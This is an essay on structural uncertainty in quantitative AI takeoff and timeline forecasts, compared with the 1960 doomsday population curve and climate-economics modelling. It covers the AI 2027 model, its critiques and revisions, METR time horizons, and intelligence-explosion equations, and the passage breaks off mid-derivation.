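# Structural Uncertainty in AI Takeoff Forecasts, Compared with the Climate Economics Debates

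## What structural uncertainty means and what the forecasts measure

Quantitative forecasts of AI progress come from models, which are sets of equations that a forecaster fits to past measurements and then runs forward. A forecast can fail because the numbers in the equations are wrong or because the equations have the wrong form. For instance, a model that assumes exponential growth has the wrong form if the growth rate was rising all along or was about to fall. Doubt about the numbers is called parameter uncertainty, and doubt about the form is called structural uncertainty. Climate economists have argued about structural uncertainty for decades, and one of its clearest cases comes from the study of population.

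### A population forecast for 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to shortly before 1958. The curve reached infinity in late 2026, and the title of their *Science* article gave an exact date, Friday 13 November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the day was a joke because it is von Foerster's birthday. The three researchers did not expect an infinite population. Their forecast was conditional on growth continuing as it had for two millennia, and they used it to argue for cutting the birth rate by about half.

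Population models of the time usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues supposed that people are different because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate better against hazards, so growth per head should rise with numbers. Write N for population and a for births minus deaths per head per year. Their assumption was a = a₀N^(1/k), a weak dependence on N whose strength k the data would settle. Putting that into dN/dt = aN and solving gives

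N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. A least-squares fit gave t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, k = 0.990 ± 0.009 and K = 179 billion. Since k is almost exactly 1, the formula amounts to dividing 179 billion by the number of years left until t₀. It missed the historical estimates by about 7 percent on average.

The mechanism had some basis. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* (Lehman, Loberg and colleagues, 2021) attributes about 12,000 years of accelerating population growth to farming, because people protect the crops and animals that feed more people, and to larger societies having more specialists and inventors. Forecasters who assumed a ceiling had done worse. The biologist Raymond Pearl and others fitted curves that levelled off at a maximum population, and the world passed each maximum.

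Von Foerster and colleagues also offered a test of reliability. They calculated that, with the evidence of their own day, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Their own forecast extrapolated only 4 percent beyond the last data point in calendar time, but the data covered about five doublings of population and that 4 percent had to contain infinitely many. The earlier forecasts also all used data from a long period when growth was accelerating, so none of them could test what happens when the acceleration stops.

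It stopped soon afterwards. Lehman and colleagues place the break in the mid-1960s, when the growth rate began a long fall as women had fewer children. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the first divergence to within a few years of the article. Population totals took longer to show the change because they include all the earlier growth. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) reports that the mismatch became evident from the late 1970s. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the projections held up fairly well until about 1993. For 2023, the 1960 formula gives roughly 47 billion people, but the actual population was 8.06 billion.

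*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) comes close to directly testing whether better numbers could have saved the forecast. Using data up to 2023, Yakovenko fitted what is in effect the same curve to the years 1700 to 2000 and found that it reaches infinity in 2030, well within the 5.5-year margin that von Foerster and colleagues had attached to their date. The 1960 article therefore estimated its parameters very well. But its margin of error measured only how far the date would move if the 24 estimates were somewhat wrong and the curve were right. Nothing in the equation could represent people choosing smaller families, whatever the values of K, k and t₀.

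### The two uncertainties on one small example

Suppose a quantity measured 100 in year 0 and 200 in year 10. An exponential curve through both points gives 400 in year 20. The hyperbola N = 2,000 / (20 − t) passes through the same two points but grows without limit as year 20 approaches.

If the year-10 measurement is uncertain by 5 percent either way, the exponential gives between 361 and 441 for year 20, and the hyperbola reaches infinity between year 19 and year 21. These ranges are parameter uncertainty, and a more careful measurement narrows them. However precise the year-10 measurement is, it can't narrow the gap between 400 and infinity, which is structural uncertainty. A measurement from year 5 would help in principle, but the exponential gives 141 there and the hyperbola 133, and that gap of about 6 percent is smaller than the typical error in the population fit.

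The boundary between the two uncertainties is less firm than this suggests, because a modeller can write one equation that contains several forms and use the data to choose among them. In the equation dN/dt = gN + sN², growth is exponential if s is zero. If s is negative, N levels off at a ceiling, and if s is positive, N becomes infinite at a finite date. Yakovenko uses a version of this equation, as do Lehman and colleagues. It reduces the choice of form to estimating s, but only if s is constant, which is itself a structural assumption. Lehman and colleagues find that s was positive for 12 millennia and then turned negative within a few years, so a statistician in 1960 could have estimated s carefully, found it positive, and had no warning of the change.

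### Four growth curves

Four curves are common in forecasts of this kind. In the table, all four pass through the same two points, 100 in year 0 and 200 in year 10. The logistic and the double exponential each need one more number, so the logistic has a ceiling M of 400 and the double exponential has a growth rate that itself grows by 5 percent a year.

| Curve | Growth equation | Solution | Doubling time | Year 5 | Year 20 |
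|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | dN/dt = gN(1 − N/M) | N = M / (1 + e^(−g(t − m))) | Lengthens; no more doublings once N passes M/2 | 146 | 300 |
| Exponential | dN/dt = gN | N = N₀e^(gt) | Constant, (ln 2)/g | 141 | 400 |
| Double exponential | dN/dt = g₀e^(ct)N | N = N₀ exp[(g₀/c)(e^(ct) − 1)] | Shrinks towards zero and never gets there | 135 | 627 |
| Hyperbolic | dN/dt = N²/C | N = C / (T − t) | Half the time left until T; zero at T | 133 | Infinite |

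In the solutions, N₀ is the starting value, m is the date when the logistic curve reaches half its ceiling, and T is the date when the hyperbola becomes infinite.

The doubling times explain why the curves diverge so sharply after running close together. On the hyperbola the first doubling takes 10 years, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into exactly 20 years. Mathematicians call that end point a finite-time singularity. On the double exponential the doublings take 10 years, then 6.6, 5.0 and 4.0. They shorten too slowly for infinitely many to fit into a finite time, so the curve is finite at every date. Both curves are superexponential, meaning that their growth rate itself rises. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, an exponential is a straight line and a superexponential curve bends upward, as Halley (2026) explains in *Hyper-exponential growth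 in an epidemic model*.

Real data can leave the choice between such curves open. The population study *Footprints to singularity* fits a double exponential plus an exponential term to within 10 percent of every population figure from 1700 to 1987. It also reports that a hyperbola fits all the data, but sets it aside for lacking a physical rationale, which may well be a good reason but does not come from the data. Forecasts based on different curves also disagree. Yakovenko modifies the hyperbola so that population peaks at about 8.2 billion around 2030, while Lehman and colleagues, whose equation levels off, expect between 10 and 12 billion sometime in the next century.

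AI forecasters now use an equation closely related to the one from 1960. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from von Foerster's hyperbola and compares it with a current model of AI systems that improve their own software. In that model too, the rate of progress rises with a power of the level already reached, and if that power is above 1, progress becomes infinite in finite time. The researchers who proposed the model interpret the infinity as the point where their equation breaks down.

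### What AI forecasts measure

Forecasters of AI progress ask two questions that are easy to confuse. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. Takeoff is the period from full automation of AI research to AI far beyond human ability, and forecasters also estimate how long it will last. A forecaster can expect a late milestone and a fast takeoff, or the reverse.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the models behind the scenario *AI 2027*, simulates both timelines and takeoff. Its main milestones are an AI that can take over all of a leading company's coding, then one that makes the company's human researchers obsolete, and finally superintelligence. The model relies on a measured trend up to the coding milestone, but after the research milestone it describes a situation nobody has observed. Its simulations of that period range from a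 takeoff lasting some months to one that stalls until more computing power is available. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, wrote that he trusts the model less on takeoff than on timelines, and does not trust it that much on timelines either.

The measured trend is the time horizon, which comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. It is the length of task that an AI completes with a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent, where length means how long a human expert needs for the same task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them it pays skilled people to do the task and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then gives each AI agent six attempts at every task and fits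 a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50 percent. (The curve is a logistic one, but it falls with task length and has nothing to do with whether progress over time is logistic.)

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they manage. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent can succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a fresh hire or a freelancer, and the tasks are tidier than most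 paid work because a computer has to be able to score them. The milestones that forecasters care about lie above 16 hours, and METR has warned since May 2026 that its measurements in that range are unreliable because its tasks do not test such lengths well.

Effective compute measures the input to an AI system as the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a company trains its next model with ten times the computation, and better algorithms get the same result from a third as much, effective compute rises thirtyfold. Combining computation and algorithms in one measure is a structural choice, because it assumes that a gain in one can substitute for a gain in the other. The AI Futures Project extrapolates time horizons to estimate how much effective compute full coding automation would take.

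Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. With an uplift of 2, a day's programming takes half a day. Better AI speeds up the engineers who build the next AI, but this feedback is weaker than the uplift factor suggests. If programming fills half of a research project's time and nothing else gets faster, even an infinite coding uplift only doubles the project's speed. The AI Futures Project includes a similar constraint in its model, where further gains in coding matter less as a company runs short of computing power for its experiments. How tightly to set that constraint is another decision about the form of the equations.

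### Why climate economics is the comparison

An integrated assessment model joins an economy to a climate to weigh the costs of warming against the costs of cutting emissions. Economic activity produces emissions, emissions raise the temperature, and an equation called the damage function converts the higher temperature into lost output. Economists use this to calculate the social cost of carbon, the money value of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Like AI forecasters, they fit a curve where data exist and use it where they do not. Economists can study what heat and modest warming have done to harvests and incomes, but they also have to estimate damage at four or five degrees of warming, which no modern world economy has experienced. METR can measure tasks of minutes and hours, but forecasters need the curve at months or years. Climate economists have publicly debated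 the consequences for about three decades, with government policy at stake, so their mistakes and remedies are on record. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) draw the same parallel in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND. They want models of AI takeoff to face adversarial scrutiny on the scale that climate models do, including attacks on their core assumptions and regular comparison of their predictions with what happens.

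## How the shape of a trend line sets the date for automated coding

One AI forecast has already received that kind of scrutiny. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over programming at a leading company early in 2027 and superintelligence follows within about a year. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic 2025), published alongside the scenario with the model's code, models the date at which AI takes over programming. Its milestone is the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, about thirty times faster. The definition also requires that 5 percent of the company's computing budget be enough to run thirty copies for every human research engineer.

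### The April 2025 model

The simpler of the model's two versions extrapolates METR's time horizon until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the 50 percent horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic used the stricter 80 percent horizon, which was 15 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between seven months for the whole period and about 3.5 months for 2024 onward, with an 80 percent range of 2.5 to 9 months.

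Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed much more about the time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland guessed that it must handle real projects of about six months. He converted this to 10 years on METR-style tasks, with an 80 percent range from one month to 1,200 years, to allow for the differences between real work and METR's tests. Jurkovic estimated a month and a half. These lengths count working time, so a month is 167 hours and a year is 2,000. From a horizon of 15 minutes, it takes a little over 16 doublings to reach Lifland's figure and about 10 to reach Jurkovic's.

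The model also needs a rule for how the doubling time changes. Lifland gave a 45 percent probability to a constant doubling time, 45 percent to each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the last, and 10 percent to each taking 10 percent more. Jurkovic gave these three possibilities 50, 40 and 10 percent. Their case for a shrinking doubling time was that recent doublings had been quicker and that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

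Next they modelled AI speeding up its own development. They assumed that half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and that AI assistance multiplies the pace of the algorithmic half. Lifland's multiplier starts at about 1.1 and rises to 8.5 at the superhuman coder, when overall progress is nearly five times as fast as in 2024. This speed-up applies under all three rules, so even the runs labelled exponential grow faster than exponentially in calendar time. The forecasters then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models in-house than they release.

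The simulation draws the uncertain inputs at random from their ranges thousands of times and records the resulting arrival dates. Lifland's inputs gave a median of August 2027 and an 80 percent interval from October 2025 to 2039. After allowing for what the model leaves out, Lifland and Jurkovic put their own medians at 2030 and 2028, respectively.

### Three rules for the doubling time

To isolate the effect of the rule, suppose the horizon is 1 hour today, the first doubling takes 4 months, and AI does not speed up research.

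| Horizon to reach | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Equal doublings | Each doubling takes 10% more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (one working month) | 22 months | 30 months | 41 months |
| 2,000 hours (one working year) | 27 months | 44 months | 74 months |
| 200,000 hours (100 working years) | 34 months | 70 months | 174 months |

With equal doublings, the time is 4 months multiplied by the number of doublings. With shrinking doublings the times form a geometric series, 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on, and n doublings take

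40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

However large n is, the total never reaches 40 months. Month 40 is therefore a finite-time singularity, and it comes at the first doubling time divided by the shrink rate (4 / 0.1). Solving for the horizon H after t months gives

H = 1 hour / (1 − t/40)^6.58

which is von Foerster's population curve with a k of 6.58 instead of 0.99. The acceleration is much gentler, because each doubling takes nine-tenths as long as the last instead of half as long, but it still ends in infinity.

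The rule also determines how much the other disagreements matter. Raising the required horizon a hundredfold, from 2,000 to 200,000 hours, adds a little over two years if each doubling takes the same time, six months if doublings shrink, and more than eight years if they lengthen. Lifland's range for the required horizon spans a factor of more than 10,000, but the exact value within it hardly matters to a forecaster who is sure that doublings shrink. Early measurements hardly separate the three curves here either, because they reach 8 hours after 10.8 months (shrinking), 12 months (equal) and 13.2 months (lengthening).

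Lifland's inputs are a starting time horizon of 15 minutes, an initial doubling time of 4.5 months and a target horizon of 10 working years. With these inputs, reaching the target takes 73 months if every doubling takes the same time, and 37 months if each doubling is shorter than the last, before counting any speed-up from AI research.

### titotal's critique and the reply

Lifland and Jurkovic described their curve in words and code but did not print its equation. In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal derived the equation and pointed out its singularity in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, regardless of where it started or what horizon a superhuman coder requires. For a date in 2030, the formula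 gives a complex number.

A Reddit user had tested this on the simulation by starting it from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. The lower start adds about 36 doublings. If every doubling took the same time, they would add 161 months, but on Lifland's inputs the curve with shrinking doubling times adds only 8, because it fits them in just before month 45. To titotal, this was a strange property for a curve that carried 40 percent or more of the probability, and one that needed strong evidence.

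In a long reply published late in 2025, the forecasters argued that the 15-nanosecond test lowers the starting horizon but wrongly leaves the length of the first doubling unchanged. If doublings get easier as the horizon grows, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon is much further back on the curve, where doublings are slow. They are right about that. Extending the 10 percent rule back 36 doublings gives a doubling time of about 16 years and puts the 15-minute horizon about 160 years away.

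But under this defence the forecast depends on two numbers, today's doubling time and the shrink rate, and only the doubling time is measured. Lifland later recalled his reasoning for the shrink rate as "We'll just set it to 0.9, seems roughly reasonable", and the April model included no uncertainty in it. With his other inputs unchanged, a shrink rate of 5 percent gives 51 months to a superhuman coder, and a rate of 20 percent gives 22 months.

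titotal also showed how little the data could say about the shape. METR's graph then had eleven points. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and the quality of fit was almost the same. One was the forecasters' curve with a shrink rate of 8.4 percent, which reaches infinity by 2030. The other had a squared term in its exponent, so that growth accelerates but never becomes infinite, and it gave a horizon of a few months at the same date. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story about which points to trust. On five of them the superhuman coder arrives somewhere between mid-2026 and 2035, depending on the curve and on whose required horizon applies. On the sixth, a logistic, it never arrives. The forecasters liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have been at home on their own blog.

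The second, more elaborate version of the model also had trouble with a ceiling. It starts from the date when AI scores 1.5 on RE-Bench, a METR test of machine-learning engineering, and adds time for the skills the test leaves out. To estimate that date, the forecasters fitted a logistic curve with an assumed ceiling of about 2.0. They reported that moving the ceiling by 0.25 shifts the date by about half a year. When titotal let the fitting program choose the ceiling, it chose one near the scores AI had already achieved, which would mean that AI never reaches 1.5. titotal didn't believe that result either, and offered it to show that early data cannot locate a logistic ceiling. But the simulation drew the date from ranges the forecasters had set by judgement, not from the fitted curve, and they later made this clearer in their write-up.

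Several criticisms led to corrections. titotal projected the research speed-up backwards in time and found that it implied AI progress about two-thirds faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI assistance sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30 percent. A coding error caused the discrepancy. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the program used a multiplier of 3.06 instead of 1.87. Fixing this alone moved the median by about nine months.

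Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, mostly in response to another critic, Peter Johnson. The revision moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change, which added 13 months, was to diminishing returns. The April version in effect assumed that doubling the speed of research permanently doubles the rate of progress. In the revised version, each doubling of cumulative research produces the same amount of progress, so a given speed-up has less effect as the easy discoveries run out. The other five months came from a change in how the model handles superexponential growth. Lifland replaced the coin toss at the start with a schedule that makes shrinking doubling times more likely as the horizon lengthens.

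With the coding error also fixed, the median was November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 had fallen from about 55 percent to about 30 percent. The forecasters treated a shift of that size as normal in a young field, and paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. But the median had moved by 27 months, almost as long as the 28 months between the forecast's publication and its original median, and about half of that shift came from changing the form of one equation.

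### Must the horizon become infinite?

Lifland still expects each doubling to be shorter than the last. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he put about 90 percent on such superexponential growth, twice his figure from the year before. His main argument does not depend on METR's data points. Suppose that one day an AI outperforms the best programmers at every task length. Its success rate would presumably stay above 50 or 80 percent however long the task, so METR's fitted curve would never cross that level and the horizon would be infinite. If that AI arrives after a finite amount of progress, the horizon has to become infinite after a finite amount of progress, which no exponential can do. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) calls this a good argument but warns that there is little data on how superexponential the growth will be.

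An AI that is better than people may not have an infinite time horizon. METR scores how often an AI succeeds, not whether it succeeds more often than people do. People also fail more on longer tasks, so an AI could beat everyone at every length and still drop below 80 percent at some length. Lifland and Jurkovic had conceded this in a note to their forecast, and titotal observed that the only argument for a curve that reaches infinity was one they would not endorse. Daniel Filan, AXRP's host, raised a related problem, which is that METR counts only the times of people who succeed. If only one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of one-hour task, and an AI does 30 percent of them, the AI's 50 percent horizon comes out below one hour although it is far better than people at that work.

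The forecasters responded by tightening the definition. They now measure a task's length by the time a typical programmer at an AI company would need, assuming the programmer eventually finishes, and count the AI as successful only if it is at least as fast and uses no more than its share of computing power. They then imagined human coders running 100 times faster than normal. If the coders always perform the same way, they finish every task in time and their horizon is infinite. If luck plays a part, they can use the extra speed to try again, and 100 attempts succeed more than 80 percent of the time as long as each has at least a 1.6 percent chance and the coders can recognise success. This thought experiment moved Lifland further towards infinite horizons, though he still gives some weight to the possibility that the success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer.

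*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a simple mechanism that produces plain exponential growth. If a task of length n consists of n independent steps and the AI gets each one wrong with probability ε, it completes the task with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 50 percent gives a horizon of roughly 0.69/ε steps, so an error rate of 1 percent allows about 69 steps and a rate of 0.1 percent allows about 690. Error rates typically fall as a power of training compute, which has grown exponentially. Under those conditions the horizon also grows exponentially, and it becomes infinite only if the error rate reaches zero.

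The case for this mechanism depends mainly on whether steps succeed or fail independently. The formula assumes that one wrong step ruins the task, but a programmer on a year-long project makes hundreds of mistakes and repairs most of them. Kwa and colleagues attribute part of the growth in horizons to AI getting better at adapting to its mistakes. An AI that repairs errors about as fast as it makes them could have roughly the same chance of success on a one-year task as on a one-month task. Lifland's view of long tasks relies on this kind of repair. He thinks that going from one minute to two requires many separate pieces of knowledge, whereas going from 1,000 years to 2,000 requires a little more of the same planning and error-correction, applied repeatedly. If he is right, an AI's success rate should fall more slowly with task length as its horizon grows. He told AXRP that this does not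 seem to be happening yet.

titotal's intuition goes the other way. There are many tutorials and worked examples for a one-week job and few for a one-year job, and current AI learns from examples. The claim that one doubling is easier than another is also hard to check on METR's tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely changes between about 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. That supports the general idea that equal ratios can hide unequal difficulty. It gives no support to the idea that longer doublings are easier, at least over the lengths METR can test, and it suggests that some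 fast doublings in the past may reflect the choice of tasks.

Someone could also accept that the horizon will eventually be infinite but deny that this matters. A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that a superhuman programmer only needs a longer horizon than one person could achieve in a lifetime. A 40-year career is about 80,000 working hours, which the horizon in the example above reaches in 65 months if every doubling takes the same time. The largest software projects have taken more than a thousand person-years, or over two million hours, and equal doublings reach two million hours in seven years. An exponential trend eventually reaches any finite requirement, so the forecast changes only if growth departs from the exponential before then.

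The argument from infinity doesn't show when the trend bends upward. It also assumes that superhuman AI arrives at some finite point, so it can't be used to work out the date. Lifland reasonably doubts that the horizon would grow exponentially and then jump to infinity, but a smooth bend could begin at a horizon of a week or a century. In the 1-hour example, suppose that each doubling takes 4 months until the horizon is 167 hours, and that each one after that takes 10 percent less time than the last. The horizon then reaches 2,000 hours after 41 months, close to the 44 months with equal doublings and far from the 27 months with doublings that shrink from the start. It reaches 200,000 hours after 53 months, about halfway between the times for the other two curves. Lifland guesses that the bend becomes substantial at a horizon somewhere between weeks and months. He has said that by this standard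 his curve is too aggressive at short horizons, and that he kept it because he found nothing better that was as simple.

The forecasters don't rely on the recent speed-up in METR's trend as evidence that the bend has begun. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that other benchmarks sped up too, including some that there is no theoretical reason to expect to be superexponential. He thought it more likely that AI companies had rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and that they could not keep doing so at the same pace. METR's researchers left a superexponential forecast out of their original paper because they would have had to rely on prior belief to decide whether each doubling should be 10 or 20 percent faster than the last.

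### The growth factor in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 still extends METR's trend, but against effective compute instead of time. The AI Futures Project explains that extending the trend by calendar date ignores the possibility that computing power and research staff will grow more slowly, and that AI will speed up research. The model therefore simulates how long a leading company takes to reach the effective compute at which the extrapolated 80 percent horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder. The Automated Coder only has to replace the company's human programmers, so it is an easier target than the superhuman coder, which has to outnumber them thirty to one and work thirty times as fast.

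The "doubling difficulty growth factor", written d, determines the shape of the extrapolation. Each doubling of the horizon takes d times as many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute as the one before. If d is 1, every doubling takes the same number. If d is above 1, each doubling takes more than the last. If d is below 1, each takes fewer, and the horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of effective compute. Lifland's median for d is 0.92, and he puts about a 10 percent probability on values of 1 or more.

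Going from 1 hour to 100 working years takes 17.6 doublings. With d = 1, they require 17.6 times as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the first doubling. With d = 0.99 the figure is 16.2, which is why Lifland says that a curve can be superexponential without its making much difference. With d = 0.92 it is 9.6. The model then converts the extra orders of magnitude into years, and assumes that later ones take longer because companies cannot keep multiplying their spending on chips and staff at the present rate for long. The extra effective compute that a higher d requires therefore tends to fall in the years when growth is slowest. Even if every doubling requires the same increase in effective compute, later doublings can take longer.

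When Kokotajlo ran the model with his own inputs and d set to 1, the Automated Coder arrived in 2034, five years later than with his preferred value. Thomas Kwa, who built an alternative model partly to avoid this parameter, writes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing d could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The 2049 date corresponds to equal doublings (d = 1), and higher values push it later still.

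Other inputs can offset the effect. When Kokotajlo combined equal doublings with the roughly four-month doubling time of recent models, he got 2030. He also questioned whether it was fair to change d and hold everything else fixed. Someone who believes in equal doublings probably understands a ten-year horizon differently from someone who expects the horizon to become infinite soon afterward, and might choose a different requirement for the Automated Coder. The required horizon is nominally a parameter, while d sets the form of the trend, but a forecaster can't sensibly choose them separately.

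The choice of shape mattered less in the old model because of that model's mistakes. With median inputs, the April 2025 version gave a superhuman coder in January 2027 if doubling times shrank and in September 2028 if they stayed constant, a gap of 20 months. Without any speed-up from AI research, the same inputs gave a gap of about three years. The model overstated this speed-up, which brought the slower curve's date forward more than the faster one's. After the forecasters reduced the speed-up and allowed for slower growth in computing power, the choice of shape made a larger difference to the date.

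Those two changes also account for most of the shift in the overall forecast. With median inputs, the new model puts the superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the old model did with shrinking doubling times. The AI Futures Project attributes roughly two of those years to a smaller speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated. Another year comes from counting computing power for experiments as an input to research, where the old model counted only labour. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff adds one year, and revised parameters, mostly for the horizon trend, add another. Only 0.6 of a year came from measured 80 percent horizons growing more slowly than the old median implied.

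The project says that remodelling changed its views more than new evidence did. Forecasters rarely publish such a breakdown, and this one casts doubt on the April 2025 intervals. The equations were the main thing that changed in those eight months, and the old model included no alternative equations apart from the three rules for the doubling time. The new median still fell within the old 80 percent interval, which ran to 2039, but largely because the input ranges were so wide.

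To choose d, Lifland wrote down how hard he thought various jumps in horizon were relative to one another, without looking at what his numbers would imply. He then looked for the value of d that best matched these judgments, giving some weight to fitting past data as well. This is more careful than settling on 0.9 because it seems reasonable, but it still measures one person's intuition. Filan asked him whether someone with other intuitions, and a curve that also fits the past, could just as legitimately put the infinite horizon in 2045. Lifland answered that this problem is unavoidable until forecasters find a trend that more people agree on how to extend.

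METR's measurements may end before the trend's shape is clear. Longer tasks are more expensive to build and to time with human experts. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up measuring time horizons by 2027, and that nobody could then tell whether horizons were shooting towards infinity or still growing at a steady exponential rate.

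## How the feedback equation decides whether progress explodes

However forecasters extrapolate METR's trend, it covers only the period before AI takes over coding. Nobody has a measured trend for the takeoff that follows, so forecasters model it as a feedback loop in which better AI does more research and more research produces better AI. Most of them take the equation for that loop from the economics of innovation, and a single exponent in it determines whether progress explodes.

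### From Jones's equation to the returns parameter

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for how researchers add to an economy's technology. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ the productivity of each. The exponent λ describes crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. When β is above zero and the number of researchers stays fixed, the growth rate of A falls as A rises, so steady growth needs more and more researchers. Economists have found this pattern in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development.

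To apply the equation to AI, forecasters let A stand for the efficiency of AI software and suppose that AI does all the research. The research workforce is then the available computing power C multiplied by A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With computing power held constant, this is dA/dt = kA^p, where p = 1 + λ − β. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden simulate what happens after AI has automated AI research. They also hold computing power fixed and make research labour proportional to the level of software.

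The growth rate of A is kA^(p−1). If p is 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If p is below 1, the rate falls as A rises. If p is above 1, the rate rises, and the solution is

A = A₀ / (1 − t/T)^(1/(p−1)), with T = 1 / ((p−1)g₀)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. This is von Foerster's population curve again, with a finite-time singularity at T. The exponent p is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, or in other words when r = λ/β is above 1. The returns parameter r also has a more intuitive meaning: doubling research effort eventually multiplies the level of software by 2^r. In the feedback loop, doubling the software doubles the effort. If r is above 1, that effort more than doubles the software again, and each round is larger than the last.

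Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put numbers into this equation. The 22 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. They use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which give an r of 1.386 and a p of 1.39. These two values are nearly equal only because β is so close to 1. Each doubling of A then takes about 76 percent as long as the one before, so the doubling times form a geometric series, as in the time-horizon forecasts, but with a ratio of 0.76 instead of 0.9. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months, provided that r stays at this level and no other bottleneck appears.

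The estimates of λ and β come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill compared software progress with the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and Chan and colleagues averaged the results. The 90 percent intervals for r are wide. Two of them, 0.727 to 2.094 and 0.380 to 2.708, include the threshold, while the interval for language models, 1.069 to 3.212, is entirely above it.

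With β at 1.01 and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, software becomes infinitely good after about six months if r is 2.094. If r is 0.727, software is about seven times better after 17 months and its growth is slowing. Both values of r lie in the same interval, and the kind of curve changes at r = 1, so uncertainty about this one parameter is also uncertainty about which kind of curve progress follows. The range of possible dates for the singularity also has no upper limit, since the date recedes to infinity as r falls towards 1.

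Ord, like most users of Jones's equation, takes λ to be at most 1, since adding researchers should not make each one more productive. The central value of 1.40 exceeds that limit, perhaps because the data cannot fix λ. Ho and Whitfill point out that when software improves at a constant rate, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort, and that this relation involves only the ratio of λ to β. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.72 gives the same r as the values Chan and colleagues use, but it lowers p to 1.28 and moves the singularity from about 17 months away to about 23. So r determines whether the model explodes, but the timing also depends on λ, which the data hardly constrain.

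### A curve that accelerates and never blows up

Ord, who works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, asks where the singularity comes from. Jones's equation raises A to a power because powers are convenient, and Ord shows that this choice does much of the work. Write the equation more generally as dA/dt = f(A). Climbing a small step dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time to climb from the starting level to infinity is the sum of all those steps:

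T = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

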